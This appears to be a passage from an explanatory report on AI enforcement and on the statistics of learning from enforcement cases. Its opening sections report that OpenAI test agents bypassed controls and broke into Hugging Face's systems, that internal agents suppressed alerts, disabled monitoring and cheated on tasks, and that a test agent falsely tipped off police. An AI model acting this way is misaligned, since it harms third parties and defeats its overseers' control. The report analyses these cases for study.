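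Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, so a model still in testing would fall outside it. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. On that reading, an agent's actions can determine whether the law applies. If the July agents had stayed in OpenAI's test environment, the AI Office would have had no case under this theory. Once the law applies, the duties still belong to the developer, which must reduce risks, report serious incidents and correct what went wrong.

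If a developer's information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model directly. Such an evaluation could record how the model behaves under set conditions, and another developer would learn more from that than from a file of company policies. No such evaluation had been reported by early December.

### Why these are not enforcement labels yet

A request for information shows that an authority has questions. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand before deciding whether anyone broke the law, and it may close the investigation without charging anyone. A complaint is a stronger sign because officials have committed to an accusation, but it gives only one side's account. California makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means the state believes them but does not claim to know them at first hand.

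News coverage can make these stages hard to tell apart. According to Infobae, Reuters called the FTC's probe the first official US enforcement action over out-of-control AI agents. A program that collects articles about enforcement actions might therefore record a violation, though the FTC has not alleged one. Recording the conduct as lawful would be equally wrong. Until a case ends, the accurate entry is "pending", with the date and the current stage.

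OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents bypassed its controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, so a dataset could record those events as admitted. It should separately record, as allegations, that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public. A developer who wants its agents to stay out of other people's systems can already use the admitted facts as an example, but it would be relying on its own judgement that the conduct was wrong, since no authority has yet ruled on it.

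### What an order could say about an agent

California has asked the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the nuisance. If it wins, the judge could order more secure test environments, closer monitoring and truthful statements about safety. Such an order would set requirements for the company but wouldn't specify what an agent should have done in July.

After the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a sensible order might forbid Anthropic to let test agents contact real authorities. But an agent would be wrong to conclude that it should never contact the police, because in some emergencies a deployed agent probably should help someone report a crime. The agent needs to learn not to report a killing without good evidence that one happened, and to check whether it has permission to contact anyone at all. The order would not need to include these rules, because the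 company's duty is to keep its tests contained whatever the agents do.

The same problem arises if the agents behave well. Two developers might both promise strict oversight but leave the same security hole in their test environments. One developer's agent finds the hole, stops and reports it, while the other's goes through it and enters a stranger's computer. Both promises were false, so a regulator could charge both developers with deception, even though the first agent did exactly what its developer should want. In practice the regulator would be much more likely to hear about the second case, but that would reflect the harm done rather than any standard for how agents should behave.

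Enforcers also have a reason to describe the agents' conduct as foreseeable, since a company is easier to blame for something it could have predicted. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed systems following the instructions they had received, not acting on their own. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

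Ferguson and OpenAI could both be right. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to steal exam answers is trying to pass, as he was told to, but nobody told him to break in. The useful rule for an AI agent is that an instruction to complete a task doesn't authorise every means of completing it. Agency law already has a version of this rule for people. A court that decided only whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack would not need to apply the rule to software.

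A completed case could still come closer to such a rule in two ways. First, the "unlawful" part of California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. If it relied on a law against unauthorised access to computers, the court might have to decide whether the agents' access was unauthorised and whose knowledge counted. That would be a ruling on what the agents did, even though the company would be held liable. Second, a judge could adopt the complaint's descriptions of misconduct as findings. The complaint describes models that "cheat on tasks", conceal their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties. The state uses these descriptions to show that OpenAI's safety promises were false, but as findings they would also give developers a short list of conduct to train against.

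Second, an order can set rules for those who act for a company. The Rite Aid order required employees to document whether each output was wrong. An order against an AI developer could require it to train and test its agents to stop and ask a person whenever a task seems to need access to someone else's system. Pusateri said OpenAI has created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, so a settlement could build on that. The settlement would then state a rule for agents, but as a term the company had accepted, not as a court's view of what the law requires.

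### Would penalties discourage disclosure?

Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies. California's complaint uses OpenAI's publications against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers could conclude that publishing less is safer.

The incentive can be put simply. Let F be what a company expects to lose if it discloses an incident, G what it expects to lose if it hides the incident and an authority finds out, and q the probability of being found out. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

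F < q × G.

If an incident has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be more than ten times the penalty for admitting it to persuade a company that thinks only about penalties to come forward. If the penalties are equal, such a company does better by staying silent unless discovery is certain. The Hugging Face attack was hard to hide because the victim noticed it. Concealment is a greater risk with near misses that nobody outside the company notices, which are also the cases other developers could learn from before anyone is hurt.

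The civil penalties in California's suit would probably not have this effect by themselves. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, and those demands could cost far more.

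Leniency also carries a risk. OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators, which suggests that voluntary disclosure was already incomplete before California sued. The reason is not clear from the figures. The company may have thought many of the incidents too minor to publish, or may still have been reviewing them.

Authorities can act on incidents without discouraging companies from disclosing them. They can require companies to report, so that failing to report is itself a violation. The White House's AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs, has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, though OpenAI and Anthropic were late in some cases, according to Ars Technica as cited by Infobae. Authorities can also make incidents more likely to be discovered, as the AI Office did when it opened a channel for whistleblowers.

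Charging a company with lying about its oversight gives other companies a reason to be more truthful, but a nuisance claim over the testing itself gives them less reason to be truthful, because an honest report of an incident is also evidence for the claim. California has brought both. A settlement that reduced the penalty for incidents OpenAI had promptly reported would show other developers more clearly which conduct the state most wants to stop.

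## How long new kinds of harm waited for a first case

California sued OpenAI about four months after OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. The FTC sued Rite Aid more than eleven years after the chain began matching faces in its stores. The enforcement lag is the time from the first documented instance of a type of harm to the first enforcement action over it. During this lag, an AI system that learned what is wrong only from enforcement cases would have no example of the harm.

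Enforcement actions here include complaints, criminal charges and orders to stop, but not subpoenas or requests for information, which involve no accusation.

### Eight kinds of harm

The table gives the earliest confirmed date for each step, whichever authority took it, so a wait could turn out to be shorter if an earlier case is found elsewhere. Two of the cases come from authorities that acted before the FTC: Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work. A dash means there is no confirmed date.

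| Kind of harm | First documented conduct | First public report | First official action | First final order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False face matches in shops (Rite Aid) | October 2012, system in use | — | 19 December 2023, FTC complaint | 26 February 2024 |
| Face photos used for training without consent (Everalbum) | 2014, OkCupid's photos go to Clarifai | — | 11 January 2021, FTC complaint and settlement | May 2021 |
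| Profiling from harvested social-media data (Cambridge Analytica) | — | — | — | November 2019, FTC |
| AI-written reviews (Rytr) | April 2021, tool on sale | — | 25 September 2024, FTC complaint and settlement | 16 December 2024; set aside 22 December 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes (James Strahler) | — | — | 23 June 2025, US federal charges | 2026, prison sentence |
| Biased automated hiring (iTutorGroup) | March 2020, applicants rejected | — | 5 May 2022, EEOC suit | 8 September 2023 |
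| Companion chatbots (Replika) | 2017, product launched | By early 2023 | 2 February 2023, Italian ban | 10 April 2025, fine; under appeal in May 2025 |
| Unauthorised acts by agents (OpenAI) | July 2026 | Summer 2026 | 30 September 2026, California subpoena; 16 November, suit | None by early December 2026 |

The start of a harm is often not documented as clearly as the official steps that follow, and the choice of start date can change the length of a wait by years. The wait in the Rite Aid case was eleven years and two months if measured from October 2012, when the company's system began running, but four years if measured from December 2019, when the false matches counted by the FTC began.

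Estimates of the wait for a first case can also lengthen when a later case concerns earlier conduct. *FTC Sets Its Eye on Algorithms, Automated Tech, and AI-Enabled Applications* (Mark, Berry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the FTC announced the Everalbum settlement on 11 January 2021. That was three years and four months after Everalbum began compiling its first training dataset. But OkCupid had handed over its users' photos in 2014, which led to an FTC case only in 2026. Counted from 2014, the wait for a first case was six or seven years.

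For Replika and Rytr, the start date is the product's launch. PYMNTS dates Replika's launch to 2017. The first harmful conversation or fake review must have come later, so these waits are upper limits.

### How wide is a "kind of harm"?

On 18 September 2024, a week before Operation AI Comply, Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises and drafts clinical notes in hospitals. The company had claimed that its software had a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning it almost never produced seriously incorrect or misleading text. Texas considered the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

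The Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), presents the case as a first. It may well have been the first about generative AI in health care, but it was not the first over false claims about AI, because the FTC had already brought such cases, including the one against CRI Genetics. With narrow enough categories of harm, one can find a first case almost every month, and many of the waits will look short because the categories themselves are new. Anyone measuring the waits therefore has to settle on the categories beforehand.

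In the hiring case, iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), its software automatically rejected more than 200 older applicants. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) calls this the agency's first suit over AI discrimination in hiring. However, the law firm Akin Gump notes that it is unclear what AI tools, if any, the company used. The alleged rule was to reject women over 55 and men over 60, which a program could apply using only an applicant's date of birth and sex. If AI discrimination means bias that a system learned from data, iTutorGroup doesn't count, and the first hiring case may not have been brought yet.

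If a wait ends only with a case that still stands, Rytr's has not ended either. By early December 2026 it would have lasted five years and eight months.

### Where the time goes

Someone has to notice the harm before a case can begin. In the iTutorGroup case, a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and got an automatic rejection. She applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few applicants would think to try this, and without the comparison a rejection looks like any other. Rite Aid's customers had even less chance of noticing, because the company told its staff not to reveal the system. Hugging Face, by contrast, could detect an attack on its own computers.

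The court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* covers one case almost from start to finish. The rejections date from March and April 2020, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The woman complained to the EEOC, which first tried to settle out of court through conciliation. When this failed, the agency sued on 5 May 2022. That was about 25 months after the rejections, or three fifths of the total time to a final order.

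The suit then took 16 months, though it never went to trial. The EEOC had to serve papers on three related companies, one of them in Shanghai. In December 2022 a magistrate judge complained that the agency had done nothing since August and ordered it to report "on pain of sanctions". The EEOC had in fact served a second company in October. The Shanghai company didn't answer the complaint until March 2023. In April the two sides planned to gather evidence first on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, and then on the rejections. They announced a settlement on 9 August, which Greenberg Traurig describes as early, and the judge approved a revised version a month later.

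The company paid $365,000 and denied wrongdoing. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so the order's rules on hiring would matter only if it resumed hiring there.

Negotiation is much harder to see in the FTC's cases because the agency usually negotiates before the public hears of them. It announced its complaints against Rite Aid, Everalbum and Rytr together with settlements the companies had already accepted. The order came 69 days after the complaint for Rite Aid, 82 days for Rytr and about four months for Everalbum. These gaps don't show that the FTC was faster than the EEOC, which sued first and settled afterwards. Rite Aid had stopped using face matching in July 2020, almost three and a half years before the complaint, and the FTC's investigation and the settlement talks probably took up much of that time.

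The order of events was different in the Garante's case against Luka, the developer of Replika. After press reports about the chatbot, the Garante opened an inquiry and blocked the app on 2 February 2023. It then took 26 months to decide on a €5 million fine. According to *AI*, the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025, Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had no way to check users' ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The interim ban protected people early, but for two years the only finding available was provisional.

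### Deadlines

Deadlines can limit how long an investigation takes, but missing one can invalidate the result. In January 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €150,000 fine that the Garante had imposed on Rai, Italy's public broadcaster, for airing a private conversation. The case did not involve AI, and the court decided it mainly on press freedom, but it added that the Garante must normally decide a complaint within nine months, or twelve if it has told the parties why it needs longer. Legance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026) notes that Italy's highest court had just treated a separate 120-day limit on the penalty stage as mandatory too, so firms can now challenge a fine because it was issued late.

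The nine-month limit applies to complaints, but the Garante opened the Replika inquiry on its own initiative, so the limit may not help Luka. If a court does annul a fine because it came too late, that ruling will not decide whether the conduct was lawful.

### Waiting for a law that fits

Sometimes an authority knows about a harm but has no suitable law. US federal criminal law did not directly address sharing intimate images without consent until the Take It Down Act of 19 May 2025, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The Act covers real images and "digital forgeries", which National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) describes as intimate images of an identifiable person, made with AI or other technology, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones.

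The lack of a federal law explains only part of the wait. IAPP writes that almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, so a local prosecutor may well have won a case before any federal prosecutor did.

The ban on publishing such images took effect at once. According to A&E, federal prosecutors charged James Strahler, an Ohio man, about five weeks later, on 23 June 2025. He had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and the Justice Department said it believed he was the first person convicted under the Act. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

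This was quick, but prosecutors could probably have charged Strahler without the new law, since he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. His sentence covers all of these crimes together. Congress cannot make past conduct a crime, so the Act could not apply to any forgery he had published before 19 May 2025, and early instances of a harm that needs a new statute may never be classed as a separate offence.

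Websites and apps had another year to set up a process for removing images at a victim's request. The FTC (2026) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude, and told them they faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In the letters, the FTC objected to the companies' lack of a removal process, not to their tools making the images. By early December, more than six months after the duty took effect, the FTC was not known to have filed a complaint under the Act.

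The wait for a first case can last years. Congress passed an older law, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, in 2016 to stop people using bots to buy up concert tickets. Mark and colleagues report that the FTC first enforced it in January 2021, against three ticket brokers. The brokers had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets using hundreds of fictitious accounts and software that hid their internet addresses. Such evidence takes longer to assemble than evidence on one man's phone.

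Lawmakers can try to shorten the wait by banning a tool outright, but the ban may be challenged in court. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If he is right, Minnesota will have to start again with a narrower law.

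### The pace of model releases

Between iTutorGroup's first rejections in March 2020 and the final order in September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A developer that released a new model every six months would release about seven in that time. When the first label arrived, its current model would be several generations newer than any model on the market when the harm began.

How much this matters depends on what the case was about. A rule against rejecting applicants for their age applies to both a simple filter and the newest model. The Replika decision remains relevant for the same reason. The Garante judged the app as it stood on 2 February 2023, before GPT-4's release, but its findings concern the company's legal basis and age checks. When the Garante tested the newer age checks, it found them still deficient.

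Delay matters more in cases about what a system itself did. If a court rules in 2028 on how OpenAI's agents behaved in July 2026, the agents in use by then may have stopped doing what the ruling describes and found other ways to exceed their instructions. A general rule about staying within one's authority would still apply, but a detailed description of the old attack might be of little use in training.

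### Measuring a wait that has not ended

Averages of completed waits leave out the harms that still have no case. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives the example of emotion recognition, software that claims to infer what people feel from their faces. Public opposition in the United States began in early 2019, and in January 2020 a witness told a congressional committee that the technology was reminiscent of "discredited pseudoscience". An advocacy group complained to the FTC about its possible use by the video-call company Zoom. By 2024, after a wait of at least five years, Sharma found no meaningful federal action.

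Statisticians call a wait right-censored when it has not ended by the time someone measures it, so only its minimum length is known. They usually handle such waits with the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

In an invented example, five of eight kinds of harm have had a first case, after 3, 4, 5, 9 and 11 years. The other three have had none so far, after 1, 6 and 9 years. The median of the five completed waits is 5 years. Treating the three open waits as if they had just ended raises the median to 5.5 years, which is also too low because those three waits are still running.

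The Kaplan–Meier method instead goes through the years in which a first case arrived. In each of them it asks what share of the harms still waiting went on waiting, and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here S(t) is the estimated share of harms that go more than t years without a first case. For each year up to t in which any harm had its first case, n is the number of harms still without one just before that year, and d is the number that had their first case that year.

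| Year | Still waiting (n) | First cases (d) | Share that went on waiting | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.571 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.381 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The count starts at seven of the eight harms because the open wait of one year is too short to provide information about year 3. It falls from five in year 5 to three in year 9 because one harm got its case in year 5 and the open wait of six years drops out. By convention, the open wait of nine years still counts in year 9 and drops out just afterwards.

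The estimated median wait is the first year in which S(t) is at or below one half. An estimated 57% of the harms still have no first case after five years, and 38% after nine, so the median is 9 years, nearly twice the figure from the completed cases. Dropping the open nine-year wait just before year 9 would change the last share to 1/2 and S(9) to 0.286, but the median would stay at 9.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight harms. A standard 95% interval for the share still without a first case after five years runs from about 20% to 94%.

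The method also assumes that a harm with an open wait has the same prospects as any other that has waited as long. This may not hold for enforcement. Some harms have no case because they are hard to prove, and others because officials don't regard them as unlawful. Sharma notes that a US standards agency defended some emotion recognition as "emerging experimental" work. Sharma also cites predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen. Police forces use it, and the FTC does not regulate them. If many harms never get a case, S(t) levels off above zero, and if it levels off above one half, there is no median to report.

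A list compiled from enforcement cases would leave out every kind of harm that has not yet had a first case. It would be better to start from a record of reported failures, such as the 283 that Raji and colleagues collected, and then look for a first case about each kind of failure.

### Is enforcement speeding up?

The confirmed dates seem to show that the wait is getting shorter. Rite Aid's conduct began in 2012, and the final order came over eleven years later. The wait was about seven years for the use of face photos in training, which began by 2014, and seven or eight years for Replika, which launched in 2017. It was about three and a half years for iTutorGroup and Rytr, whose conduct began in 2020 and 2021.

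Much of this pattern would appear even if enforcement had not changed. A harm that began in April 2021 cannot have a completed wait of more than five years and eight months by December 2026. If three new harms began at the start of every year and waited 1, 3 and 8 years for an order, all three from 2014 would have their orders by the end of 2026, after an average wait of 4 years. Of the three from 2024, only the one with the 1-year wait and perhaps the one with the 3-year wait would have theirs, so the average completed wait would be at most 2 years, even though enforcement was no faster.

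A fairer comparison uses the same period for every harm, such as its first four years. None of the three harms that began before 2020 had a final order within four years, while both of those that began in 2020 and 2021 did. This is only weak evidence of a speed-up, because the FTC later withdrew one of the two orders and the other may not have involved AI. The comparison also leaves out harms from those years that still have no case, and Rite Aid's wait would shrink to a little over four years if its harm were dated from December 2019.

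The claim is more convincing for first steps than for orders. The Garante banned ChatGPT in 2023, soon after its release in November 2022. California served OpenAI with a subpoena less than three months after the attack on Hugging Face and sued within about four months. But nobody outside the FTC knows when it began to look at Rite Aid or Everalbum. The 2026 response may look faster partly because the FTC chose to confirm an investigation that it would once have kept quiet. Hugging Face, the victim in July, was also a technology company that could see the intrusion, which shortened the discovery stage without any effort by regulators.

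The Garante acted early, but three years after its ban it had not yet secured a lasting order against OpenAI. *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (Pollina, 2025) recalls that the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, the year after the ban. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision the same day. According to PPC Land, the ruling rested almost entirely on one procedural point of EU data protection law. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers the findings against OpenAI hard to contest on the merits and says the Garante may appeal. The Garante has taken the decision off its website, according to a notice on the page for its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), leaving no official text from which to learn what OpenAI had done wrong.

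If California's suit over the Hugging Face attack takes 16 months from complaint to settlement order, as the iTutorGroup case did, the first final order about an AI agent's unauthorised acts will come in March 2028. It could come much later if the company contests the charges.

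## What can be inferred from a few cases that enforcers chose

Even after enforcers have brought their first case over a kind of harm, many incidents of that kind may never lead to a case. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers maintain.

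### What followed 1,060 incidents

The researchers first needed a list of possible responses. Many incidents had ended with a statement or a vague promise to investigate, and a random sample might have included few stronger responses. So they picked out 671 incidents with some tangible result, such as a refund or a redesign, drew 200 of these at random and sorted the responses into ten types. They then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to identify which types appeared in the summaries and news articles for each of the 1,060 incidents.

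| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Fines, criminal charges, bans or dismissals | 114 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

One incident can appear in several rows. Xiao and colleagues count penalties and compensation together as "remedy", and 15% of incidents had at least one of the two. Courts, regulators and other public bodies imposed the penalties in 101 of the 114 incidents that had them, including Rite Aid's five-year ban. Not all of the 114 would be usable as enforcement labels. In one, a German magazine dismissed its editor-in-chief for publishing an AI-generated fake interview.

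To check the model, people coded 200 incidents, with ten positive and ten negative examples for each type of response. The model's coding matched theirs on 87% of the actions, and on 19 out of 20 for penalties. Even one error in 20 could mean a large undercount, because about nine incidents in ten had no recorded penalty. If the error was a missed fine among the ten negative examples, and the model missed fines at the same rate elsewhere, it would have missed about 95, and the true total would be nearly double. One mistake can't establish such a rate, but the 11% is clearly a rough figure.

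The repository also relies mainly on news reports, so it probably overrepresents prominent incidents. Some incidents may be included only because a regulator acted, which would make enforcement look more common than it is. On the other hand, the collection ends in December 2024, so its latest incidents had little time to lead to an enforcement case.

Some of the incidents were controversies in which nobody broke the law, and the study did not separate them from the rest, so 11% is also not the share of unlawful conduct that enforcers punished.

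### Labels that exist only where someone looked

Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases a decision-maker chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases him. If judges jail the people most likely to flee, a program trained on the released defendants will learn from an unusually reliable group.

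Doctors have the same difficulty when they confirm a disease only in the patients they chose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied this as verification bias, which can distort estimates of diagnostic accuracy.

A learner can get around the problem if, among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of which to examine was unrelated to the answer. That assumption fails when a judge notices something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. It may also fail when FTC staff choose a company because a former employee sent them documents or because it seems likely to settle. A dataset compiled from complaints would rarely show either reason.

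De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard adjustments for biased samples often fail with selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the cases a decision-maker selected, even if the record contains everything the decision-maker knew. With enforcement data, one obstacle is that an agency may never pursue some kinds of conduct, which leaves no labelled examples of them to adjust.

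Bail records at least contain both outcomes, since some released defendants return to court and others don't. The FTC publishes its complaints and orders but seldom announces that it examined a company and found nothing wrong. Almost every label drawn from enforcement therefore marks a violation, and a learner has few confirmed examples of lawful conduct to compare it with.

### Learning from violations alone

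Computer scientists call this situation positive-unlabelled learning. Some of the positive examples have labels, and everything else could be positive or negative. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases a patient has but not the ones she doesn't have. A record that doesn't mention diabetes may belong to someone without diabetes or to someone with undiagnosed diabetes.

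For enforcement, let x be a description of some conduct. The probability that it leads to a case is then

P(case | x) = e(x) × P(unlawful | x),

where e(x) is the probability that an enforcer pursues conduct of that description if it is unlawful. The formula assumes that enforcers never bring a case over lawful conduct, which the Rytr reversal already makes doubtful.

Most methods add a second assumption, that e(x) is the same number c for every kind of violation. Under this assumption, a model that predicts which conduct leads to a case will correctly rank conduct by how likely it is to be unlawful. Dividing the model's output by c gives the probability that the conduct is unlawful. If an advertisement has a 4% chance of leading to a case and enforcers pursue 10% of violations, there is a 40% chance that the advertisement is unlawful.

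Enforcers don't pursue every kind of violation equally often. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that the labelled examples may be those that were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. Customers who were guaranteed an income from an AI-run shop know exactly how much they lost, while a shopper who is falsely matched by a face recognition system may only be puzzled. A model trained on past cases could give the face matcher a low score because such harm is hard to discover, and its developer could mistake the low score for evidence that the conduct is probably lawful.

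The data alone also aren't enough to determine c. If 1,000 incidents led to 20 cases, perhaps only 20 incidents were unlawful and enforcers pursued them all, or perhaps 400 were unlawful and enforcers pursued 5% of them.

Tax authorities face a similar problem, since a firm with no fraud finding may never have been audited, or the auditor may have missed the fraud. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on an artificial dataset in which a third of the positive cases were hidden. The model estimated the hidden share at 23%, but its starting assumption was about 24%, so the data added almost no information about how many cases were hidden.

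In further simulations, the hidden cases were the ones that looked most like honest firms. When the model used only each firm's own features, its score for ranking hidden cases fell from 0.76 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding information about links between firms raised it to 0.72. Customer complaints might similarly help find hidden AI harms, because the company under suspicion doesn't write them.

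A ranking can be useful even when nobody knows how many violations are hidden. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) ranked US hospitals by how suspicious their Medicare data looked, then compared the ranking with Justice Department press releases about fraud. The department named 21 of the top 50 hospitals (42%), compared with 5% of hospitals nationwide. Some of the other 29 may also have committed fraud, so 21 is the minimum number of correct flags.

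The simplest way to handle unlabelled conduct is to treat all of it as lawful. Bekker and Davis call this assumption naive but say that people often make it, because it allows them to use standard methods. A short calculation shows how little the absence of a case reveals. Suppose there is an even chance that some conduct is unlawful, and enforcers pursue 10% of violations and nothing else. If no case ever follows, the probability that the conduct is unlawful falls only to

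(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If enforcers pursue 1% of violations, it falls to 49.7%.

### Which disputes reach a judgment

After an enforcer or a victim makes an accusation, the two sides can settle or litigate, and their choice affects which cases judges decide. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains Priest and Klein's model and reviews four decades of evidence on it.

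In the model, every dispute is a point on a line, further to the right the more careless the defendant was. The legal standard is also a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins any case to the right of it. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. They go to trial only if

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J.

P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages. If a trial would cost $200,000 more than a settlement and the damages are $1 million, they go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

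Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, and the defendant places it one standard error to the left. They put the plaintiff's chances at 50% and 16%, and the gap of 34 points leads to a trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard errors to the left and the defendant places it three, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but they agree that the plaintiff will almost certainly lose, so they settle. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones.

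From this, Priest and Klein predicted that as both sides become better at judging their cases, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50%, wherever the legal standard lies, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee report that most studies find other rates, but that the basic claim about selection has held up well. In a study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. A study of cases in New York City is a rare exception that found little or no sign of selection.

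Priest and Klein thought the selection of cases for trial was so strong that no one could infer anything about the law from success rates at trial. Klerman and Lee think this is too pessimistic, partly because Priest and Klein took the US settlement rate to be 99% when it is closer to two thirds.

FTC cases don't fit the model's assumption of equal stakes. If the agency loses at trial, it may lose a legal theory that it wanted to use against a whole industry, while a company may worry more about private lawsuits that could follow. FTC settlements also become published orders, whereas private settlements often leave little public record. The best-known labels came from settlements, which under the model tend to be the clearer cases. A learner is therefore likely to lack the close cases, which would reveal most about where the law draws the line.

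A settlement doesn't prove that a company clearly broke the law, though. A small company might accept an order in a doubtful case because a trial would cost more than the product feature it has to give up is worth. Rytr settled, and a later Commission decided that the complaint had not shown Rytr's conduct to be unlawful.

### Twenty cases and two

Enforcers' choice of cases can make one kind of violation look much more common than another when both are equally common. Suppose companies make 200 unlawful false claims about AI, and AI systems cause 200 other unlawful harms. Suppose also that enforcers pursue 10% of the false claims, because the advertisements are public and the law is familiar, but only 1% of the system harms. They would bring 20 cases over false claims and 2 over system harms.

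A learner that treated the 22 cases as typical would conclude that 91% of unlawful conduct (20/22) consists of false claims, when the true share is half. More data would not correct this error, because ten times as many violations of each kind would produce 200 false-claim cases and 20 others. The learner would again estimate 91%, with more confidence.

Of the FTC cases counted earlier, nine were over false claims and one was over a system's output. That split could have come from a process like this, or from a market in which false claims really are much more common.

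An AI system that learned from these 22 cases would have 20 examples of how not to advertise and two of harm that a system caused. It might reasonably become careful about advertising while remaining careless about causing harm, although both problems were equally common.

### Twelve incidents and no case

Suppose a developer finds 12 incidents in which an AI agent entered someone else's computer system, and none has led to a completed enforcement action. If each incident had the same independent chance p of leading to one, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)¹², which equals 5% when p is about 22%. By the usual 95% standard, the record is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 22%.

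The calculation treats all 12 incidents as finished, but many may be too recent for an enforcement action to have been completed. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), half of the violations in one group of companies took at least two years to come to light, and the longest delay was 16 years. If only six incidents are old enough for a completed action to be likely, the upper limit rises to 39%.

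That paper treats a company as honest once it has gone eight years without a fraud finding, because only 2.2% of the frauds took longer to detect. But that percentage is based only on frauds that regulators eventually found, and nobody knows how many they missed.

The incidents may not be independent either. If all six older ones happened at two companies, and the authorities make one decision about each company, there are only two decisions. The upper limit is then 78%, so the authorities could be acting against most companies in this position even though the 12 incidents led to no case.

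### What a correction would need

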